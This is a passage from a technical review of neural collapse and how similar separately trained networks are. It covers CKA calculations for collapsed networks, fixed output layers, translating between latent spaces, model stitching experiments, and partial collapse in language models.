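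Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, applied this model to cross-entropy with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes. Let $H$ contain the features of all training examples. The model minimises

$$\text{average cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

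They proved that with balanced classes and at least as many features as classes, every global minimum is a simplex ETF with variability collapse and self-duality. They did this by finding a lower bound on the loss and working out when the loss reaches it. A simplified version of the proof, without biases, shows where each property comes from.

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so if the examples of a class have different features, replacing them all with their average cannot raise the average loss. This replacement also always reduces the penalty on $H$, so at the minimum each class must have a single feature vector $h_k$.

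Now consider the margins $(w_k - w_j)\cdot h_k$, the amounts by which the correct logit exceeds each of the others. For a given average margin, convexity makes the loss lowest when all margins are equal. The average margin itself is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (w_k - \bar w)\cdot h_k$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight vector. To make this as large as possible for a given penalty, $\bar w$ must be zero and every $h_k$ must be the same multiple of $w_k$, which is self-duality. Equal margins then require $\lVert w_k\rVert^2 - w_k\cdot w_j$ to be the same for every pair of classes. Swapping $k$ and $j$ shows that all the weight vectors have equal length, so all the angles are equal as well. Since the vectors add up to zero, their cosines are $-1/(K-1)$.

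Zhu and colleagues also showed that, with more features than classes, every local minimum of this model is global, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a worse one. In their experiments, ResNet-18 networks collapsed under three quite different training algorithms, and overparameterised networks collapsed even with randomly assigned labels.

The model is limited because it leaves out the images. In a real network, features come from weights shared by all images, and weight decay penalises those weights rather than the features. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof of neural collapse in deep networks trained end to end by gradient descent. The proof covers networks that end in at least two linear layers and are trained with squared error and weight decay. The first layer must have at least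 as many units as there are training examples, which is far wider than usual.

Suppose such a network fits its training labels almost exactly. The output layer then gives all examples of a class the same output, which fixes the part of their features that affects the logits. The rest could still vary. But weight decay brings the last two linear layers into balance:

$$W_L^\top W_L \approx W_{L-1} W_{L-1}^\top$$

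where $W_L$ is the output matrix and $W_{L-1}$ the one before it. The layer below the output therefore produces almost no activity in directions that the output layer ignores. In the networks this proof covers, weight decay thus nearly empties the feature directions that equal logits leave free, at least for training images.

This establishes variability collapse. To show how the class means are arranged, Jacot and colleagues also require the solution to be close to a global optimum or to remain stable under a large learning rate. The class means then approach equal lengths and right angles to one another as the number of final linear layers grows. Subtracting the overall mean from a set of equal-length, orthogonal vectors gives a simplex ETF.

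*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) extended the theory to modern architectures. With either cross-entropy or squared error, the global optima of these networks are nearly collapsed, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with the number of blocks $L$. To see why depth helps, suppose each block takes a number and adds a fraction $a/L$ of it. Together, the $L$ blocks multiply the number by $(1+a/L)^L$, which approaches $e^a$ as $L$ grows, while the squared weights add up to only $a^2/L$. A very deep network can therefore move features to new positions while adding almost nothing to the weight-decay penalty, so treating the features as free variables is a good approximation.

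The result describes the best possible solution but doesn't prove that training finds it. For blocks with two linear layers, it holds only if weight decay weakens as depth increases. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, Súkeník and colleagues found that deeper networks collapsed further, but they trained them for 5,000 epochs, far longer than most networks are trained.

### The CKA of two collapsed networks

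Collapse makes it possible to calculate CKA without looking at a single image. Take $n$ training examples in $K$ classes of equal size. If the centred features have length $r$, the dot product of two examples is $r^2$ when they share a class and $-r^2/(K-1)$ when they don't. The whole table of dot products is therefore

$$(XX^\top)_{ij} = r^2\,\frac{K}{K-1}\left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j] - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

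The bracket is the centred label kernel. CKA is the cosine between two such tables, and the factor in front doesn't affect a cosine, so any two collapsed networks have a CKA of exactly 1 on their training data, even if they have different architectures, different numbers of features and entirely different early layers. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) works in the other direction, computing both variability collapse and the simplex arrangement from this table and the labels alone when classes are balanced.

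Two networks may also collapse onto different labellings of the same examples. Let $c_{kl}$ be the share of examples that belong to class $k$ for the first network and class $l$ for the second, and suppose that each labelling has $K$ equally large classes. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{K^2\sum_{k,l} c_{kl}^2 - 1}{K-1}$$

If the labellings are identical, $c_{kk} = 1/K$ and CKA is 1. If someone assigned both labellings independently at random, each $c_{kl}$ is close to $1/K^2$ and CKA is close to zero. Chance leaves the counts slightly uneven, which gives an expected value of

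$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{K-1}{n-1}$$

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this value is 0.00018. It is slightly above zero because the sample is finite. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove such effects in every case.

Two networks would thus score 1 if they collapsed onto the same random labels and about 0 if they collapsed onto different ones, even if neither network had learned anything about what the pictures show. This seems to conflict with the results of Morcos and colleagues, whose networks memorised the same shuffled labels but still differed greatly in their later hidden layers. Most likely, those layers had not collapsed. Near-zero training loss is enough for the outputs to agree, but collapse takes longer and is strongest in the penultimate features.

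For test images, the simplest assumption is that each network places an image exactly at the mean of the class it predicts. Suppose that two networks agree on a share $q$ of the images, that each predicts all classes equally often, and that their disagreements are spread evenly over the other classes. Then $c_{kk} = q/K$, every other $c_{kl}$ is $(1-q)/(K(K-1))$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \left(\frac{qK-1}{K-1}\right)^2$$

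| Two collapsed networks with ten classes | CKA |
|---|---|
| Training images, same labels | 1 |
| 50,000 training images, independent random labels | 0.0002 |
| Test images, same prediction for 95% | 0.89 |
| Test images, same prediction for 90% | 0.79 |
| Test images, same prediction for 80% | 0.60 |
| Test images, same prediction for 10% (chance) | 0 |

The assumption about disagreements makes little difference at high agreement. If the ten classes formed five easily confused pairs and all disagreements fell within those pairs, CKA at 90% agreement would be 0.80 instead of 0.79.

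Two networks can therefore score 0.79 even if their features contain nothing except the predicted class. The formula gives about 0.74 for a thousand classes and the 13.9% disagreement that Kornblith and colleagues found between their most similar ImageNet networks. Real networks can score higher or lower than these values because their test features vary within each predicted class. That variation raises the score if the networks share it and lowers it if they don't.

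### New images, unequal classes and too few dimensions

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training images went with lower test accuracy or with features that worked less well for other tasks. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and argues that measurements of networks' feature layers don't support full collapse. Papyan and colleagues' measurements on training images after hundreds of epochs are strong evidence against so general a claim, but the objection is stronger for new images.

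Noisy data can widen the gap between training and test images. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of networks trained on separately drawn datasets with independent noise. For a two-layer linear network with more training examples than input dimensions, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations:

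$$\rho = \frac{s}{s + 1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $s$ is the signal-to-noise ratio and $\alpha$ is the number of examples per input dimension. With $s = 10$, the correlation is 0.91 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.5 at $\alpha = 1.1$. It falls to zero at $\alpha = 1$, where the network can only just fit every example, including the noise. With fewer examples it rises again, reaching 0.42 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Nonlinear networks, including image classifiers trained with noisy labels, showed a similar dip. Two networks can therefore fit their training data perfectly and still represent new inputs differently. The networks in a seed pair are trained on the same noisy labels, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

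Unequal class sizes also break the symmetry, because larger classes count for more in the loss. Súkeník and colleagues note that a simplex ETF is no longer expected to be the optimum in this case. Two networks might still approach the same lopsided arrangement and have a high CKA, but the label kernel would no longer predict their features exactly.

A simplex with $K$ corners needs at least $K-1$ dimensions. When there are more classes than that allows, several arrangements can be equally good. *CÆNL* (2026) points to recent work on the case where $K$ lies between $d+2$ and $2d$. With exactly $2d$ classes, the widest arrangement puts them at the two ends of $d$ perpendicular axes, so each class has one opposite and is at right angles to all the others. The symmetry doesn't determine which classes are opposites. Suppose two networks with five features and ten classes both collapse onto this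 arrangement but have no opposite pair in common. Each class's dot product with itself is the same in both networks, but its dot product with its opposite in either network is different in the other, so their CKA is only 0.5. Complete collapse therefore guarantees a common geometry only when the optimal arrangement is unique up to rotation. This is less of a problem for image classifiers, which usually have more features than classes.

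### Collapse in earlier layers

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured collapse at every depth of three architectures, on the training images of five datasets. Variation within classes fell steadily through the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving further apart up to the last layer. Collapse therefore extends well below the penultimate layer, though in a weaker form. In the networks trained on CIFAR-100, however, within-class variation did not drop significantly over training.

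If two networks both become more like the label kernel with depth, CKA between them on the training images should tend to rise toward the output. This is compatible with the studies in which similarity falls with depth. Mehrer and colleagues, for instance, used test images, and their networks' representations of images in the same class still varied a good deal.

### What collapsed features still contain

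Even on the training images, collapse is never complete. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

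The researchers recovered these smaller groups with a clustering method that had no access to the original labels. A linear classifier trained on the recovered groups then identified the ten original classes in test images with over 93% accuracy. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs. The images must have produced this structure, because the training labels did not distinguish airplanes from dogs.

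CKA would hardly register fine structure within the main clusters, because the large distances between those clusters dominate the table of dot products. Two collapsed networks could score close to 1 whether they divide their clusters in the same way or in unrelated ways. Mean CCA, by contrast, weights all directions equally, so unrelated variation in hundreds of directions where the features barely vary could produce a low score for two networks with almost identical class means. Yang and colleagues did not compare separately trained networks, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the fine structure such networks share.

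Truong and Phan (2026) compared collapsed networks with one another in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*. They trained five small fully connected networks on MNIST until within-class variation had almost disappeared, then aligned each pair with a rotation. When they applied one network's output layer to another network's aligned features, the logits were off by 12% to 19%. These errors were systematic enough that they could identify which network the output layer came from in all 20 ordered pairs, using the average logits for each class and different images for the reference and the test. They did no better than chance when they used the accuracy on each class instead. The sample is small and the dataset is easy, but the results show that collapse can leave stable differences between individual networks.

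Some of these differences may lie in the class means. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with ten seeds on each of four datasets. On MNIST, the measure of within-class variation fell from 1.25 to 0.004. The class means came less close to their ideal, a perfect simplex. The distance $\delta$ between the means' table of dot products and the simplex's, both scaled to norm 1, ended at an average of 0.27 on MNIST and 0.19 on CIFAR-10.

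If variation within classes is negligible, this distance translates directly into similarity to the label kernel:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{features}, \text{labels}) = 1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

The average CKA with the label kernel is 0.96 for MNIST and 0.98 for CIFAR-10. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between two networks' tables can be at most the sum of their angles to the label kernel. So even though collapse is imperfect, two networks at these averages must have a CKA with each other of at least 0.86 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

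### Late collapse and early alignment

Collapse happens late in training. In Truong and Phan's networks, within-class variation fell below the chosen threshold only after 335 to 360 epochs. Kapoor and colleagues found that most alignment between seed pairs arises in the first epoch, so collapse cannot be its cause. Collapse onto labels also cannot explain why their networks trained without labels align, or why early layers are highly similar.

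Part of the final geometry exists before collapse is complete. Truong and Phan examined three of their networks at epoch 200 and again at collapse. The number of directions with measurable variation fell from between 105 and 138 to about 50. A second count, which weights directions by their variance, was between 7 and 8 both times, close to the nine dimensions of a ten-class simplex. The later phase of training mostly removed weak variation around an existing structure. Because epoch 200 is already late in training, these measurements can't establish that the structure was present from the first epoch.

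Yang and colleagues observed the order of events more directly. With five merged labels, and also with twenty labels made by splitting each class at random, the features first formed ten clusters that matched the original classes, and later formed the clusters dictated by the training labels. The structure that networks share can therefore reflect real resemblances among the images early in training, with the labels accounting for more of it by the end.

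Collapse best explains two findings in networks trained for hundreds of epochs, a CKA close to 1 on the training images and output weights that line up with the class means. It explains much less about networks trained for less time or with other settings. The ImageNet networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy had a class separation of 0.349, whereas complete collapse would give 1.

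Complete collapse also can't explain why separately trained networks agree on which classes are similar. Mehrer and colleagues found that the distances between class centres were highly consistent across seeds. In a perfect simplex these distances are all equal, so two networks couldn't both place cats closer to dogs than to trucks.

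## Tests that exchange, freeze or replace the output layer

A similarity score compares two trained networks without changing either. Researchers have also intervened on the networks themselves. They have frozen the output weights before training, moved an output layer from one network to another, and joined the lower part of one network to the upper part of another to see whether the combination still works.

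### Output weights chosen before training

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, gave the output layer random weight vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and never updated them. They also scaled the features of every image to length 1. The logits were

$$z_k(x) = \alpha\; q_k \cdot \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert} + b_k$$

where $q_k$ is the fixed weight vector of class $k$. Training adjusted the layers below, the biases $b_k$ and a single scale $\alpha$. Without that scale, a ten-class network with no biases could point its features exactly along the right weight vector and still give the right class a probability of only 0.23.

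| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, trained output weights (%) | Accuracy, fixed output weights (%) | Share of parameters fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 93.14 | 0.07 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73 | 77.67 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3 | 75.3 | 8.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.0 | 11.8 |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9 | 65.4 | 52.6 |

The largest loss in accuracy was half a percentage point, in a network with more than half of its parameters in the output layer. Fixing the output weights considerably raised the training error on CIFAR-10, however. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that the network could no longer fit difficult training images by making their feature vectors longer.

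Output vectors frozen at random values contain no information about cats or dogs, so the layers below must learn to map cats to the direction of the cat vector. Another random draw would produce an equally accurate network with unrelated output weights.

Similar output weights do not prove that two networks learned similar things. If a researcher gives both networks the same frozen weights $W$ and biases, their output layers are identical before training begins. If the trained networks then produce equal logits, $W(h(x)-h'(x))=0$, so their features already agree in every direction that affects the logits, without first being aligned. The researcher's choice of $W$ would have produced that common coordinate system.

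Trained output layers approach a simplex ETF under neural collapse, which suggests using one as the fixed weights. Zhu and colleagues fixed the output layer to a simplex ETF on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that they could also reduce the number of features to the number of classes without losing performance. With a thousand classes, a simplex ETF is almost the same as Hoffer's orthogonal vectors.

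Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021) report in *Regular Polytope Networks* that accuracy does not fall when the weight vectors are at the corners of a simplex, a cube or an orthoplex (the shape with a corner at each end of every axis). A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, enough for all the ImageNet classes.

Fixed weights may even help when some classes have far fewer examples than others. Training the output layer on such data doesn't always lead to a simplex, but according to the analysis in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022), if the layer is fixed from the start as a randomly oriented simplex, the features still converge to its corners. Because the orientation is arbitrary, *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) can recompute the simplex closest to the current features at each training step.

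Freezing the output layer hurt performance in language modelling. Hoffer and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words. Random orthogonal weights gave poor results. Fixed word vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives related words similar vectors, worked much better, but perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) was still 81.2, compared with 74.1 for trained weights. Hoffer and colleagues suggest that the relations between words and their very unequal frequencies explain the poorer results. Having fewer features than words is probably not the whole explanation, because fixed weights worked for ImageNet's 1,000 classes in networks with only 256 or 512 features. The language experiment also fixed the input word vectors, so the output layer may not account for all of the drop in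 performance.

These experiments show that image classifiers can be accurate without learning their output weights, but not that trained weights are arbitrary. In ordinary training the weights and features adapt to each other, and the weights may come to reflect which classes are alike. This seems to matter a good deal when the classes are words.

### Using another network's output layer

After ordinary training, one network's output layer usually fails on another's features because each network has its own coordinates. In the earlier example, network A's weight vectors were (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog", and network B's features were A's rotated by 45 degrees. If we attach A's output layer to B's features, the first cat, at (0, 1.41), and the second dog each get a logit of 0 for both classes. Rotating B's features back by 45 degrees corrects all the logits. The two cats alone are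 enough to determine this rotation, which also corrects the logits for the dogs.

Real networks need more examples. A researcher shows both networks the same inputs, called anchors, and finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings A's centred features closest to B's. B's output layer can then read A's features:

$$z(x) = W_B\big[\,Q\,(h_A(x)-\mu_A)+\mu_B\,\big]+b_B$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two networks' average features. Truong and Phan used this correction for the means in their experiment with collapsed networks. The fit requires only pairs of feature vectors, without labels.

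In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023), Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues tested such maps on six pretrained image networks and a set of pretrained language models. They froze the networks, trained a linear classifier on each one's features, then applied the classifiers to the features of other networks. The number of anchors was comparable to the number of features, so usually in the hundreds. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

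| Data | Classifier on its own network | Other network, no map | Other network, rotation | Other network, any linear map and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 16 | 93 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76 | 7 | 71 | 68 |
| MNIST | 96 | 15 | 91 | 94 |
| TREC (types of question) | 87 | 20 | 79 | 82 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 78 | 7 | 66 | 66 |

A rotation, fitted after scaling each feature to the same variance, recovers most of the accuracy. The language models had learned from text without these question types or topics as labels, so the labels can't have made their features compatible. The image networks are weaker evidence, since several had learned from ImageNet labels. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) also found that classifiers largely kept their accuracy when a linear map connected them to the features of another language model.

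Another solution is to describe each input in a way that doesn't depend on the network's coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replaced each feature vector with its cosine similarities to $m$ anchors:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x),h(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(h(x),h(a_m))\big)$$

Rotating or uniformly rescaling the features doesn't change these numbers. With the two cats as anchors, the first dog is (0, −1) in both A and B. An output layer trained once on such relative representations can be used with any network, if the networks' features differ mainly by rotation and scale.

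Moschella and colleagues exchanged output layers between language models without any further training. On TREC, the exchanged layers gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76, compared with 88 for layers that stayed with their own model and 21 for layers exchanged using ordinary features. An output layer trained on English product reviews scored 83 on the features of a Spanish language model and 90 on those of its own English model.

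The exchange worked less well with many classes. On CIFAR-100 sorted into 20 broad classes, one vision transformer's output layer scored 84 on a smaller transformer's features, not far below the 92 it scored on its own features. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it scored 48 instead of 79. Angles between features are therefore similar enough across these networks for broad distinctions, but much less reliable for fine ones.

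Later methods removed the need for a special output layer. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) converts one network's features into relative representations and then into the other network's coordinates, where an ordinary output layer can use them. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) links each example to its nearest neighbours in each network and aligns the two resulting graphs. This worked better than a direct rotation when there were 50 or fewer anchors, and it also performed well with no anchors, using only each example's class. Knowing which clusters correspond seems enough to find much of the alignment an output layer needs.

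### Stitching networks together

Exchanging output layers tests only the penultimate features. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi extended the idea to earlier layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with a small "stitching layer", which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. They froze both networks and trained only this layer to predict the correct labels.

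The receiver was AlexNet, which has an error of 43% on ImageNet. The senders were trained on ImageNet, on scene photographs in the Places dataset, or on both. The table gives the combined network's error in percent.

| Stitch after | ImageNet sender | Sender trained on both | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Layer 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| Layer 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| Layer 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
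| Layer 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%. Adding one made the first layers almost interchangeable, but the fifth depended on what its original network had learned to classify. The experiment didn't test AlexNet's later layers, which are fully connected.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to argue more broadly that good networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the combined network's error minus the receiver's. For pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer and in every architecture they tried. When they stitched self-supervised ResNet-50 networks into one trained with ImageNet labels, the penalty was at most about 5 points.

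CKA and stitching can disagree about how similar SimCLR and supervised networks are. Grigg and colleagues found, using CKA, that the two diverge in their last layers. Bansal and colleagues compared the same two kinds of network with both methods. CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across the layers of their CIFAR-10 networks, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

Labels affected the later layers. The first half of a network trained only to separate animals from objects, or trained on partly random labels, worked as well as an ordinary network's, but stitching in its later layers lowered accuracy considerably. Senders were better when they were wider or trained on more data. For example, the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000.

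### Why stitching is easy near the output

A trained stitch could succeed using class information alone, and simple algebra shows that at the penultimate layer this is always possible. The logits of the combined network are

$$W_B\,(S\,h_A(x)+t)+b_B$$

where training chooses the matrix $S$ and the vector $t$. Suppose that B has at least as many features as classes and that its class weight vectors are linearly independent. Then for any matrix $V$ and vector $c$, some $S$ and $t$ make this expression equal to $V h_A(x)+c$. Training the stitch on labels is therefore equivalent to training a completely new linear classifier on A's features. B's output layer makes no difference to the best result, and one of Hoffer's random output layers would do just as well.

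So a small penalty at the penultimate layer shows only that a linear classifier can separate the classes in A's features about as well as in B's. This is true of any accurate sender, because its own output layer is such a classifier. Bansal and colleagues checked that untrained senders perform badly, particularly in late layers, which rules out a stitch powerful enough to learn the task by itself. But untrained features don't separate the classes, so this check can't show whether trained networks have more in common than separable classes.

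The algebra doesn't apply below the penultimate layer, where the receiver is no longer linear, but experiments suggest a similar problem. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one small ResNet could often feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing activations unlike those the receiver normally gets, which happened to give the right answers.

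Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, confirmed this suspicion. For each layer of a ResNet-18, they looked for the most compatible layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. Matching with stitches trained on labels was correct only 64% of the time. Between networks with different seeds, it was correct 35% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA. Detectors trained on each layer's normal activations could often distinguish stitched activations from normal ones perfectly, even when the stitch joined corresponding layers near the end of the network.

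They recommend direct matching, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) had compared with label training. It fits the stitch to the receiver's own activations without labels. It always identified the right layer within a network, and did so 66% of the time between networks when they scored it by accuracy.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether compatible networks must use the same information. They gave each MNIST digit a background colour that matched its class, then compared a network that had learned to recognise colours with one that had learned to recognise digits. The two were compatible at every layer. In a stricter version, the sender saw plain colours without any digits, and the receiver had learned only from grey digits. The combined network matched each colour to its class with 100% accuracy, although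 the images contained nothing the receiver had learned to recognise.

They then replaced the sender with random points, scattered around a random centre for each class, and stitched these into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In another test, they connected a sender trained on ImageNet to the upper layers of a network trained to recognise birds from recordings of their song, and the combined network sorted photographs into ten classes. A third sender was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which texture no longer indicates the class. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each stitch position.

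| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet photographs into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

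Accuracy was highest at the output layer in all three cases. Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to well-separated clusters, and accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters overlap more. They could also stitch a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked best in the later layers.

These results are strong evidence against interpreting compatibility in late layers as shared knowledge. They are weaker evidence for early layers, where the clustered noise failed. A failed stitch is also inconclusive. Balogh and Jelasity consider label-trained stitching a suitable way to show that two networks are incompatible, but Smith and colleagues object that training may have failed to find a good map.

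### A stricter stitching test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this criticism and propose a remedy. Their test checks whether two networks disregard the same differences between inputs:

1. Take a training image and record the sender's activations at the layer to be stitched.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activations in the sender.
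3. Feed this artificial input to the complete receiver, and train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response.
4. Test the combined network on ordinary images.

If the receiver also responds to the artificial input as it does to the original image, the stitch learns a useful map. Otherwise it learns from misleading targets and fails on ordinary images.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the same network, a network with another seed, a SimCLR network, and a network that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel added to each image to mark its class. With ordinary stitching, all four were highly compatible in deep layers, even with direct matching. Avoiding labels therefore doesn't solve the problem when two networks group the same images into the same classes. With the new test, compatibility declined more sharply for the other-seed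 network than for the identical one, more sharply still for SimCLR, and most sharply for the coloured-pixel network, where it quickly fell to chance.

The new test separates networks that use different clues, and the researchers got similar results with VGG-16 and vision transformers. But it is also much more demanding. The artificial inputs start as noise and may not resemble photographs, and Kapoor and colleagues found that even seed pairs agree less in deep layers on unfamiliar images. A low score could therefore reflect disagreement about inputs that the networks would never normally receive. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known correct measure of functional similarity to check theirs against.

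### Compatibility compared with CKA

Stitching has some advantages over CKA. Its result is a change in accuracy, which is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9. It can also show that one network's features improve another while the reverse exchange doesn't. And it ignores features the task doesn't need. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand random numbers to a network's features would lower its CKA with other networks, whereas a stitch could give them zero weight.

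CKA uses no training or labels, and it reflects how examples are arranged within each class. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, to derive a limit on the error of a stitched network. Close alignment can therefore guarantee compatibility under the conditions of that theory, but poor alignment doesn't rule it out.

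The small cat and dog networks show that CKA and the results of exchanging output layers can differ widely. Networks A and D have a CKA of only 0.5, yet A's output layer classifies D's features perfectly without any map, because the networks differ only in a unit that the output layer does not use. Networks A and B have a CKA of 1, even after we swap B's two output weight vectors so that it labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. If we then fit a rotation between their features and attach B's output layer to A, every picture gets the wrong label. A stitch trained on the correct labels would hide this disagreement by turning the features around so that B's output layer classifies them correctly.

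## Language models and models with no common labels

A language model is also a classifier. It reads the beginning of a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. The output layer's weight vector for a token is called that token's unembedding.

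Most image classifiers have too few classes for equal predictions to determine all their features. Language models don't have this limit because their classes are tokens, which far outnumber their features. In a language model with 1,024 features and 29,233 tokens, the differences between unembeddings can span all 1,024 dimensions. When they do, the identifiability theorem implies that two models with exactly equal predictions must have features that are linear transformations of each other.

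Language also provides richer training targets than a single correct label per picture. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) studied models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with a child's vocabulary. More than half of its text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. To predict well, a model must give the comma a probability of about 0.75 and divide the rest correctly among the other continuations, which constrains the relative logits of several tokens at once. But cross-entropy only weakly constrains the logits of the thousands of tokens that almost never follow a given text, so two good language models can still have a large logit distance.

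### Why language models collapse only partly

A simplex with 29,233 corners needs 29,232 dimensions, so the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse is impossible in a space with only 1,024. Ambiguous text is another obstacle. A model computes its features from the words so far, so "Once upon a time" produces the same features whether a comma or a word comes next, and one feature vector can't be at the centre of both classes. Token frequencies are very unequal. In TinyStories, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Developers also rarely train language models for more than a few epochs, whereas image networks collapse over hundreds.

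Wu and Papyan trained models with 30 architectures, ranging from 64 to 1,024 features and 1 to 12 layers, for up to ten epochs. Larger and longer-trained models moved partway toward collapse. Features that preceded the same token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between clusters, and extra width helped more than extra depth. The class means spread more evenly over a sphere, the natural substitute for a simplex when there are too many classes to form one. The models' predictions also agreed more often with the nearest class mean. However, self-duality did not consistently develop with scale, and the unembeddings did not line up with the class means.

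Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of a two-layer model, changing only the order of the training data. Differences in how evenly the class means were spread explained about 49% of the variation in loss on new text. Partial collapse therefore correlates with better prediction even among models of the same size.

They did not compare the copies' features with each other, and partial collapse alone wouldn't make those features alike. Two models could each spread 29,233 points evenly over a sphere in 1,024 dimensions and still place different tokens next to each other. If separately trained models place the same words close together, it is probably because those words occur in similar contexts.

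### Measured similarity between language models

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches the linear relation that their theorem predicts. They began with two small networks that sorted points in a plane into 18 classes using only two features in the penultimate layer. Another network with the same architecture had generated the labels, so a perfect fit was possible. Mean CCA rose to its maximum within about 4,000 updates. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 images to identify which patch from the lower half of an image belonged with a given patch from the upper half. Linear similarity between separately trained networks rose during training, and it also rose with more data and as the hidden layers were widened from 64 to 8,192 units.

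To test full-sized language models, they recorded features from the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, at the last hidden layer and three earlier layers. They compared every pair of models with SVCCA, keeping the 16, 64, 256 or 768 highest-variance directions. Features from the last layer were much more strongly correlated across models than those from the earlier layers.

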